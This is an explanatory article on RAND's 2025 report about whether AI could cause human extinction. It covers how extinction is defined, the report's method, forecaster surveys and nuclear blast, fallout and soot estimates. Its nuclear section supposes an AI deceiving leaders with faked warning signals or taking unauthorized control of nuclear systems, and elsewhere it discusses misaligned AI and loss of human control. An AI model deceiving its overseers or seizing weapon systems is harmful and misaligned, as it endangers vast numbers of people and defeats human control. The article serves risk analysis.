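# RAND's 2025 report on whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction

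## The report and what it means by extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is a research report that the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit policy institute, published on 6 May 2025. Its authors, Michael J. D. Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examined whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human on Earth by using nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, or gases that would heat the planet until people could no longer live on it.

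RAND's researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, and they could not determine whether one could do so with pathogens. They judged the gases they studied to be a true extinction threat, but could not determine what an AI would contribute to it. These findings appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the report at length. The article also gives the report's overall conclusion that extinction is not a plausible outcome unless some actor intends it, and that even then the actor would have to overcome "significant constraints".

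### Where the project came from

Vermeer is a senior physical scientist at RAND who studies technology policy for homeland security, criminal justice, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. He described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion piece that Scientific American published on the same day as the report. RAND made its name during the Cold War with strategies for preventing nuclear catastrophe, and Vermeer wrote that he and his co-workers take large threats to humanity seriously. He also wrote that pandemics and nuclear war worried him more than "AI doom" did, so he proposed a project on the AI threat.

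The team, a scientist (Vermeer), an engineer and a mathematician, began as skeptics. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to describe one. Their skepticism gives some weight to their admission that extinction is possible, since they did not expect to make it. It may also have shaped what they were willing to count as a threat, as their critics have complained.

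RAND gets most of its funding from sponsors. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists American federal agencies, state and local governments, allied governments, universities and nonprofits among them. RAND says philanthropic gifts support work on questions too big, complex or new for clients to take on. In his article, Vermeer describes the extinction project as his own proposal and mentions no sponsor.

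The proposal was a response to a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. (Vermeer's article dates the statement to 2024. *Extinction from AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, reprints it with the correct year.) Hundreds of people signed it. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), they included Bill Gates and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

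The sentence is short enough for people with very different views to sign it. It contains no probability, no date and no explanation of how the deaths would happen. It also puts the word "extinction" beside two dangers that could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave most of the species alive. Vermeer's team read the sentence literally and asked what it would take for AI to cause human extinction, though it can also be read loosely as a call to treat AI as a very serious danger.

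### The assessment of 2024

RAND had studied AI as a catastrophic risk for the government shortly before. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned work from a research center that RAND operates for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published, unclassified literature on six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Lathrop was one of two researchers on the AI part and Moon one of two on nuclear war, but Vermeer was not an author.

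The team could estimate how often some hazards occur. An eruption of the largest class comes about once in 15,000 years, and an asteroid some three kilometers across strikes about once in 10 million years. They gave no figure for AI, calling the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions about how to build and use the systems. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling to go on. They did conclude that AI makes other catastrophic risks worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and that it could destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure. They said it might also lead to "human disempowerment", meaning that people lose the power to direct their own affairs.

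Their summary listed ways to respond to and recover from the other hazards, such as stockpiling food for a nuclear war or speeding up the development of medicines for a pandemic. For AI, they wrote that this category did not apply because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. Emergency planners cannot prepare for a disaster without some idea of what would happen.

The 2025 report can be seen as an attempt to fill that gap, at least for extinction. Willis and colleagues examined how bad six hazards might be, how likely they were and what governments could do about them. Extinction was only the upper end of their scale. They counted damage to ecosystems and the breakdown of societies as well as deaths, and they included harms that build up slowly. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, by contrast, studied only AI and extinction, and they tried to work out how one could physically lead to the other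 instead of summarizing what others had written about the likelihood.

The two studies differ on whether nuclear weapons could cause extinction. The summary of the 2024 assessment warns that the ecological damage from a nuclear war "could result in human extinction". The 2025 report, which Moon also co-wrote, found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. These statements don't quite contradict each other, because the first is a possibility noted in a review of the literature and the second is a judgment about what existing arsenals can do. Still, a citation of "RAND" on nuclear extinction is ambiguous unless it names the study.

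### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Writers on this subject use three terms that overlap, and a good part of the disagreement over the report comes from sliding between them.

*Human extinction* is the death of every human being. A *global catastrophe* gravely harms civilization around the world but leaves survivors. Congress used roughly this second sense in the 2022 act, which refers to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Other definitions set a numerical threshold. Willis and colleagues discuss one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. They point out that the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 meets this threshold, and that cancer meets it every year if only deaths are counted. According to the scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), the Global Challenges Foundation sets the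 threshold at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

*Existential catastrophe* can mean different things to a philosopher and a federal official. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to start academic research on the subject, defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, another philosopher, adopted this broad sense and gave the example of a world locked under a totalitarian regime. In this usage, extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe among several. Congress, however, defined existential risk in the act as only the potential for human extinction.

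Three cases make the differences easier to see.

Suppose first that a war kills four billion people, half of humanity. This would be a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds above and by far the worst event in recorded history. It would not be extinction, because four billion people would survive, about as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense depends on whether civilization ever recovers, because his definition requires permanence. Willis and colleagues observe that one might not know in advance whether a collapse will be permanent.

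Vermeer gives the example of a plague that kills 99.99 percent of people. In a world of a little over eight billion, more than 800,000 would survive. Cities, states and industries would presumably be gone, but Vermeer does not count this as extinction because he thinks the species could recover from far fewer survivors.

In the last case, nobody has to die. An AI, or a small group of people who control one, takes permanent control of a population that goes on living but can never again decide its own future. Bostrom and Ord would call this an existential catastrophe, but neither the act's definition nor the question Vermeer's team set out to answer covers it. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes a milder version that worries some safety researchers, called "enfeeblement", in which people gradually hand over control until they can no longer direct events or even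 follow them.

Not everyone at RAND who fears a bad outcome from AI expects it to be permanent. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, a panel discussion RAND published in 2024, Jonathan Welburn described a worst case in which the owners of capital hold all the new technology, the wealth and the decisions. He thought this state could do harm for generations but would be temporary, which puts it outside Bostrom's definition. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the 2024 assessment, worried about a "slow-moving catastrophe" that wears away institutions and people's control over their lives, and he thought it could happen without any superintelligent machine. A study that counts only the death of everyone would leave out both outcomes.

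Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us", and that the team was interested only in "a complete wipeout of our species".

There is a decent case for such a strict definition, because whether anyone is left alive is a question of fact on which a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician can make some progress. People disagree on moral grounds about what humanity's potential is, so physical analysis can't settle whether a given future would be a drastic loss of it. Largely for this reason, *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field that Bostrom helped to found, recommends separating the study of extinction and catastrophe from the ethics of human existence.

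The rule leaves out loss of human control, the outcome that many people worried about AI put first. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of existential risks, complained in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. The group considers loss of control the main danger and argues that extinction could follow at any later date. This objection concerns the report's choice of question, so it would stand even if every calculation in the report were correct.

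Because the rule is strict, the report's finding that nuclear weapons are not a plausible route to extinction would hold even if a nuclear war killed billions of people. Vermeer called such a war "cataclysmic".

### How few people could rebuild the species

Humanity can be extinct in this sense while some people are still alive, if there are fewer of them than the *minimum viable population*, the smallest group from which the species could recover. A few hundred people stranded at a polar research station, for example, might be the last humans. Vermeer puts the minimum at "a few thousand people" but does not derive the figure in his article. Willis and colleagues report a similar convention from research on forecasting, which counts humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. They note that others count it as extinct only when no one is left.

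Estimates of this kind come from conservation biology and start with inheritance. A small group loses genetic variety because some gene variants, by chance, aren't passed to the next generation, and its members increasingly have to mate with relatives. In the standard model, variety shrinks each generation by a fraction 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective population, meaning the number of breeders in an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose variety at the same rate. With an effective population of 50, the loss is 1 percent per generation, or about 18 percent over twenty generations (roughly five centuries for humans). With 500, it is 0.1 percent per generation and about 2 percent over the same period. By an old rule of thumb, a population therefore needs an effective size of 50 to avoid the worst of inbreeding in the short run and 500 to stay healthy in the long run.

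Those figures are effective populations, which are smaller than head counts because real groups include children, old people and adults who have no offspring. If the effective population is between a tenth and a third of the total, an effective population of 500 means 1,500 to 5,000 living people. That is one way to arrive at "a few thousand", though the ratio is uncertain.

Bad luck can also wipe out a small population, through a failed harvest or disease outbreak that a large one would survive. To estimate the minimum size needed, biologists simulate a population many times and find the size at which it survives for a chosen number of centuries in, say, 99 percent of the runs. A higher required percentage or a longer period gives a larger minimum. The figure therefore depends partly on how much safety biologists choose to require, and no one has tested it on humans.

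It also assumes that the survivors can find each other. If Vermeer's plague struck evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors and a town of ten thousand would have one. Eight hundred thousand people spread that thinly would not be a population in the biologist's sense until they came together, which they would have to do while feeding themselves without an industrial economy. But no real plague strikes evenly. Communities that cut themselves off in time might escape with their families, skills and food stores intact, and a few of those would give the species a better chance of surviving than a far larger number of scattered individuals.

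The report also accepts that a population above the threshold could still die out. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, it says there could be "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population", because the survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

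## Testing a hypothesis instead of estimating a probability

Vermeer's team tested a hypothesis rather than estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone. In Scientific American, Vermeer worded the hypothesis as "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". He expected it to hold because he thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to wipe them out with any tool it might have.

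RAND's team tested the hypothesis that AI could not cause human extinction. One sound scenario, in which an AI kills everyone by steps it could really carry out, would refute it. The team looked for such a scenario among three means of extinction. Had all three failed, that would not have confirmed the hypothesis, because a fourth might have worked, though a skilled search of the most promising means could have justified more confidence in it.

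The hypothesis is also about what people can describe, and a danger can exist before anyone can describe it. A physicist in 1900 could not have explained how a single bomb might destroy a city, but in 1945 an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. So the hypothesis could be true today even if some future AI will be able to cause extinction.

### What "conclusively" demands

Vermeer does not define "conclusively" in his article, but the way the team judged its cases suggests that a scenario must meet three conditions to refute the hypothesis. The means must be able to kill everyone or leave too few people to rebuild the species. The steps must be feasible, and the AI must contribute something, because otherwise the weapon or chemical would pose the same threat without it. If it is merely possible that the scenario meets one of these conditions, it isn't conclusive.

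This standard determined how the authors treated two of the three findings. On pathogens, they wrote, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that they could not determine whether the scenario was a "likely extinction risk" but "cannot rule out the possibility". That does not falsify the hypothesis, since a scenario that might work is not conclusive. They called the gas scenario only "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" because the AI's contribution was unclear.

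A standard this high puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks AI is dangerous. A more worried team could have started from the opposite claim, that nobody can show conclusively that humanity would survive a hostile AI. The pathogen finding would not have refuted that claim either, so we learn little from the fact that the hypothesis survived a test. The findings about each means of extinction are more informative, because they would be the same whichever claim the team had started from.

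### From three findings to one verdict

The team neither confirmed the hypothesis nor cleanly refuted it. The nuclear route appeared closed, the pathogen route was undetermined, and the gas route was open except for the AI's part in it. Vermeer wrote that eliminating everyone would be "very hard", though not impossible, and that each scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out". The difficulty comes from obstacles the team found on all three routes, but a single route they could not rule out is enough to leave extinction possible.

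This verdict doesn't include a probability and is compatible with almost any. The chance that AI causes extinction this century is roughly the product of three others: the chance that someone builds a system able to attempt it, the chance that such a system (or a person directing it) does attempt it, and the chance that the attempt succeeds. To use invented numbers, if each chance is one in a thousand, the product is one in a billion, and if they are 50, 40 and 50 percent, it is one in ten. The verdict gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

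"Immensely challenging" doesn't rule out a 50 percent chance of success, because difficulty depends on who is trying. Landing people on the Moon was immensely challenging, and NASA managed it in six of its seven attempts.

Readers have still turned the difficulty of causing extinction into a probability. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reported that, according to Vermeer, extinction by AI was possible but "highly unlikely". *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by critics at the Existential Risk Observatory, summarized the report's conclusion as "highly unlikely, since it is difficult to kill all humans". The report's wording is partly to blame. "Plausible" can mean either conceivable or fairly probable, and "likely extinction risk" is an odd phrase for a test of what is possible.

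### Whether an AI could, leaving aside whether it would

The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. This was a good place to start because scientists can already study how a disease spreads and how strongly a gas warms the planet. A future AI's aims will depend on how its developers train it and who gets to use it, and nobody can observe either yet. Finding that no AI could succeed would also have settled the matter, whatever the AI's motives.

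The critics at the Existential Risk Observatory praise the report for focusing on capabilities instead of alignment, which is the question of whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended. They think a sufficiently capable AI is dangerous either because it is misaligned or because someone with bad intentions controls it.

A study of capability could in principle rule out extinction by AI, but it can't show that extinction is probable. Even if the team finds a workable scenario, it won't happen unless someone builds an AI system that aims to cause extinction or gives a system that aim.

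### Scenarios and what they leave out

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observed that people mostly describe the risk of extinction vaguely and argue for it from general principles, without showing how today's systems could lead to it. Working through scenarios addresses this problem. Chin proposes mapping each danger from a hazard, through an event, to the harm. For a biological or chemical weapon, the hazard is an AI model that can help someone make it, the event is its release, and the harm is mass injury and death.

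Laying out a danger this way shows where people can interrupt it, which a probability estimate, such as 5 percent, does not. For example, a developer can test its model for dangerous abilities or check who its customers are.

One weakness of scenarios is that each added detail makes them easier to picture but less likely to come true. A plan with ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working, succeeds only about 11 percent of the time. But the low odds of one scenario do not limit the total risk, because an adversary that can retry a failed step will do better, and there may be many possible plots.

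### What forecasters have estimated

Vermeer wrote that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and that his team was "skeptical of the value of predictions like these for policymaking and risk reduction". He called extinction "highly uncertain" but didn't set out a case against the forecasts in the article. One possible argument is that the range is too wide to guide policy, since a government could ignore a risk near 0 percent but would have to treat one near 10 percent as an emergency.

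The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters worked through four stages and could earn rewards for accuracy and for written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts on the hazards in question, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

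The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI alone was 0.38 percent, according to figures a reader posted in the discussion below the announcement.

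Participants argued for months, with money on offer for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Those who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and disease, so a general outlook may have shaped their answers along with the evidence on each hazard. The choice of participants also mattered. A passage quoted in the same discussion says that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with only 9 percent of the superforecasters.

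The question's format can also affect estimates. In a companion survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, a gap as large as the one between 1 percent and one in a hundred million. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems right, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

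The forecasters' track records don't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their accuracy over three years gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 6 percent to one of 1 percent. Nobody could confirm a correct prediction of extinction, because no one would survive to check it.

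These forecasts are now of mainly historical interest. Participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Newer surveys give higher figures, but for different outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its best-known question asks for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The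 mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers, with about a quarter of the researchers putting the risk at 25 percent or more.

Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the latest round replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. The organizers think the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues used to compile the invitation list. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give the same chance to automating every occupation until 2098. The two achievements seem very similar, and the organizers have no clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

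Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey in which people attending a talk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5 percent. People who go to a talk on AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most about extinction risk from AI.

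The AI Impacts question is also broader than the one Vermeer's team asked, because it covers people permanently losing power to AI as well as extinction. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly never kill everyone, but sees a one-in-five chance that people will permanently lose power to it, should answer 20 percent, so it is a mistake to cite that answer as a 20 percent chance of extinction.

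In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a different outcome, an AI catastrophe, which its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. More than seven billion people could survive such a global catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

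Some individuals do give figures for literal extinction. In a social media post, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of what people loosely call "doom". He also told CNN, as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

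### The case for using numbers anyway

The usual reply is that policymakers have to weigh dangers against each other somehow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists individual estimates of the probability of doom that range from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. It concedes that no objective probability is available, but argues that even subjective estimates are "important inputs for prioritization and policy decisions".

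With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and a one-in-ten chance amounts to 800 million. A government should spend very different sums on these two risks, but it can't tell from "not ruled out" which one it faces. An official who declines to name a figure still has to decide how much to spend, and spending nothing in effect treats the risk as tiny. Vermeer himself weighs the risk to some extent when he argues that people shouldn't give up the benefits of AI to avoid an uncertain catastrophe. That argument is much easier to accept if the chance of extinction is one in a billion than if it is one in ten.

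The estimates may still be inaccurate, and they are probably more useful for comparisons than as absolute levels. For example, the panel's estimate of the risk was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The same people answered the same question for both scenarios, so some of their biases should cancel out.

Scenarios could also improve the estimates. Chin cites a definition of risk modeling in which analysts write out the steps to a disaster partly to estimate its probability. A forecaster who has no idea how to judge "extinction by AI" might still judge reasonably well whether inspectors would notice a group of factories making a restricted gas. Vermeer's team wrote out the steps but did not estimate probabilities.

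### Three known technologies, and the ones left out

The team chose its three means because people commonly regard them as existential risks. It did not examine technologies that nobody has built. Vermeer mentions the idea that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would use nanotechnology (here, machines on the scale of molecules) to take over the Earth and wipe people out. He calls this one of the "most extreme cases" of what people assert.

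Keeping to known technologies let the team work with real quantities, such as the approximate number of existing warheads, the spread of past plagues and the heat a given gas traps. No calculation could show whether a hypothetical molecular machine would kill everyone, because analysts do not know how fast it would copy itself, where it would get its energy or whether it would work at all.

This approach has two drawbacks. Vermeer's stated reason for the hypothesis covers any tools an AI might hypothetically have, but the team tested only three. And since only a conclusive scenario could refute the hypothesis, its wording ruled out refutation by any speculative technology before the work began, however dangerous that technology might turn out to be.

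The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the report gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three means. The group argues that RAND's researchers, in listing the AI's options, were trying to predict what something vastly smarter than they are would do. A beginner at chess might guard against three ways of losing to a grandmaster and still lose in a fourth.

A commenter on the group's essay replied that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, and that the critics ought to name a method the team had missed. The reply has some merit, because even a very intelligent AI would be bound by physics. Any method of extinction has to reach everyone. It can attack people place by place, spread from person to person, or ruin something everybody depends on, such as the climate. The team's three technologies include an example of each. A new weapon would face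 many of the same obstacles, including the energy and materials it needs, the remoteness of some communities and the time survivors have to react, so the team's findings have some bearing on other technologies.

It isn't relevant enough to settle the objection. The gas scenario suggests that the laws of physics permit extinction, so physical limits alone can't show that people are safe. Some other obstacles, such as the number of nuclear warheads, result from human decisions, which a sufficiently persuasive AI might influence.

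On the other hand, nobody can test the claim that some unnamed method would work, and a critic could make it against any study. It is better taken as a warning that the report is likely to err by making extinction seem too difficult. A method the team overlooked could make extinction easier than they thought, but it could not make the gases or pathogens less dangerous.

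## Nuclear weapons: why the authors judged extinction implausible

RAND's authors judged it implausible that an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, mainly because they thought that even firing every warhead on Earth would leave survivors. To succeed, the AI would have to get the weapons fired, and the resulting war would have to leave too few people to rebuild the species. The authors did not consider the first step hard enough to be reassuring.

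### Three ways an AI could bring about nuclear use

The first way begins with a government deliberately putting AI into its chain of nuclear decisions, according to The Sociable. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls the agreement encouraging but not binding. He also thinks it overshadows a harder problem, the use of AI elsewhere in the nuclear command system. In the United States, AI is likely to enter early-warning sensors and decision-support tools first, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. One hazard there is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgment.

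The second way is deception. The report distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an adversary that convince leaders a strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data or signals. Leaders have little time to check a false signal. Willis and colleagues note that a missile would probably arrive within tens of minutes of being detected, and that several countries keep weapons ready to launch within minutes of an order.

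A false alarm of this kind has already happened without any AI or deceiver. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new. The false signal looked wrong to him, but a capable deceiver would presumably fake a more convincing attack.

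In the third case, an AI gains control of nuclear systems without authorization. The authors set this case in a future with weak nuclear safeguards and expect the AI to work through computer networks, not physical equipment.

According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, RAND's authors considered deception and unauthorized control to be serious risks but not existential ones, because they had concluded that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". Their finding depends on what the weapons can physically do, so it is not evidence that an AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war.

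### Blast

The physical test assumes a larger attack than any of these methods would be likely to produce. In Scientific American, Vermeer supposes that an AI can launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives a total of about 12,512, with 5,889 in Russia and 5,244 in the United States. Thousands of these are in storage or awaiting dismantlement. An AI that tricked one government into attacking another would not decide how many weapons either side fired.

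For comparison, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers wars involving up to 2,000 warheads. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, also suggest that a country at war would use about half its arsenal.

The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. Divided among 12,000 warheads, that is 12,500 square kilometers each, or a circle 63 kilometers in radius. A one-megaton bomb, which is more powerful than nearly all of today's warheads, wrecks most houses within about 7 kilometers, an area of about 150 square kilometers. Twelve thousand of them would wreck 1.8 million square kilometers, or 1.2 percent of the land.

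The share of people killed would be far higher, because people crowd into cities. Willis and colleagues report that Cold War models of an all-out nuclear exchange between the superpowers often showed hundreds of millions of immediate deaths. An AI that aimed the whole arsenal at cities could kill more. But well over a billion people live in the countryside. India alone has more than 600,000 villages, about 50 for every warhead in the world.

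### Fallout

Radioactive fallout reaches much farther than blast. When a bomb explodes at or near the ground, it pulls soil and debris into its cloud, and the radioactive particles drift downwind and mostly land within a day. A bomb that explodes high in the air causes blast damage and fires over a wider area but leaves little local fallout. One warhead can't cause both the most fallout and the most blast or fire damage, so adding the worst cases together would overstate the harm.

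Vermeer wrote that there aren't enough warheads to "fully irradiate" the world's usable agricultural land. His article doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. The world has about 48 million square kilometers of agricultural land, about a third of it cropland and the rest pasture. To contaminate all of it, 12,000 warheads would each have to cover 4,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Rhode Island.

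Willis and colleagues cite a 1976 estimate by the physicist Bernard Feld that a bomb that explodes on the ground and gets one megaton of its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometers. Most warheads are much smaller, so the last column of the table assumes an average yield of 200 kilotons, half of it from fission, and a lethal area that shrinks in proportion to the fission yield. Both columns assume that no fallout lands in the sea or on ground another bomb has already covered, which exaggerates the result.

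| Land | Area (million km²) | Area per warhead (km²) | Share covered with 1 megaton of fission each | Share covered with 0.1 megaton of fission each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All land | 150 | 12,500 | 20% | 2% |
| Agricultural land | 48 | 4,000 | 63% | 6% |
| Cropland | 16 | 1,300 | 100% | 19% |

Vermeer's claim holds for agricultural land even with the larger bombs. For cropland alone, it holds only because real warheads are smaller, so the claim depends on the size of the weapons as well as their number.

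Covering an area with lethal fallout also wouldn't kill everybody in it. Feld's estimate uses a dose of 5 grays, which would kill many people who received it over a short time. But fallout weakens quickly. By a standard rule of thumb, radiation falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level two days after an explosion, and to about a thousandth after two weeks. People who stayed in a good basement for those two weeks could live. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which take about 30 years to lose half their radioactivity, would contaminate crops for decades. Survivors who ate those crops would get more cancers, but most could still have children.

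The finest fallout particles spread around the world. An early-1960s assessment put the average dose people had received from 92 megatons of fission at 98 millirem. Willis and colleagues scale up from that figure to estimate that a lethal dose for the average person would take roughly 500,000 megatons. The arsenal in the table's last column totals 1,200 megatons of fission, which would give each person about 1.3 rem. That is around five years of natural background radiation and about a four-hundredth of the lethal dose.

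### Soot and famine

Nuclear winter is a more serious threat to the species because it would also affect countries that were not bombed. Burning cities produce soot, and a large enough fire can carry it high into the atmosphere. Sunlight warms the dark particles and lifts them into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash them out. They can stay there for years, dimming the sun and cooling the ground.

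The best-known study of the resulting famine is *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* by Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). They used a climate model to simulate the effects of soot from six hypothetical wars, ranging from 5 million to 150 million metric tons. They used the resulting changes in temperature, sunlight and rainfall to simulate major crops and the world's fish catch, and estimated how many people the remaining food could support. In the worst case, a war between the United States and Russia, the calories from crops fell by about 90 percent within a few years. *Extinction of the human species* puts the death toll at more than 2 billion for a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion for one between the United States and Russia.

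Even if the higher figure is right, more than a billion people would survive. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a war would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt only to a limited extent. The article *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues in which trade continued and people adapted quickly on a large scale. Rivers and colleagues concluded that international cooperation, new ways of producing food and food aid could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. That is probably too hopeful for a war in which an AI is trying to kill everyone, since the AI would likely attack ports and governments too. A 2025 study by Jehn and colleagues found severe disruption to trade even in ordinary nuclear wars, including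 smaller exchanges.

### The comparison with the dinosaurs

Vermeer argued that even if an AI exploded its weapons over the places with the most fuel to burn, it would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Moon and Edward Geist, a RAND policy researcher, gave the numbers behind this kind of claim in their nuclear chapter of the 2024 assessment. Their chapter is much less alarming than the assessment's summary, and they considered extinction unlikely with any arsenal that has existed so far.

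They imagined an attack with fifty 15-kiloton bombs on each of the 31 cities that had more than 10 million inhabitants in 2016. Each city would produce at most 5.22 teragrams of soot. If nearly all of it reached the stratosphere, the total would be just under 165 teragrams, slightly more than in Xia's worst case. The asteroid impact put between 750 and 2,500 teragrams there, at least four and a half times as much.

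But an AI could burn far more than 31 cities. Geist and Moon concede in a footnote that an attack on every city of more than a million people could produce an extinction-level amount of soot under worst-case assumptions. There were about 500 such cities in 2016, and at 5.22 teragrams of soot each they would produce about 2,600 teragrams. Geist and Moon dismiss this scenario because they find it implausible that every city would meet those assumptions.

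That total is surely too high, since a city of one million has much less to burn than a city of ten million. By United Nations figures for 2016, about 500 million people lived in the 31 largest cities and 1.7 billion in all cities of more than a million. If soot rises in proportion to population, the total would be about 550 teragrams, which is still less than the asteroid produced, though no longer by a wide margin. Vermeer's comparison is probably right, but it depends on assumptions about how cities burn.

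The asteroid impact isn't a very good guide to human survival. Small mammals and birds lived through it without grain stores or fishing boats, so people, who have both, might survive as much soot as the dinosaurs faced. But a fifth of the soot might do much more than a fifth of the harm because, as the National Academies note, the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

Alan Robock, a leading researcher on nuclear winter and one of Xia's co-authors, has warned for decades about famine after nuclear war. He believes a severe nuclear winter would end civilization. Yet Willis and colleagues quote him as saying that "we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way".

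### Where the climate models disagree

Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A team led by Jon Reisner expected a nuclear war to produce less soot and spread it less widely than Robock's group did. Geist and Moon show that if 6 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, as in Reisner's work, the attack on 31 cities puts less than 10 teragrams there instead of almost 165.

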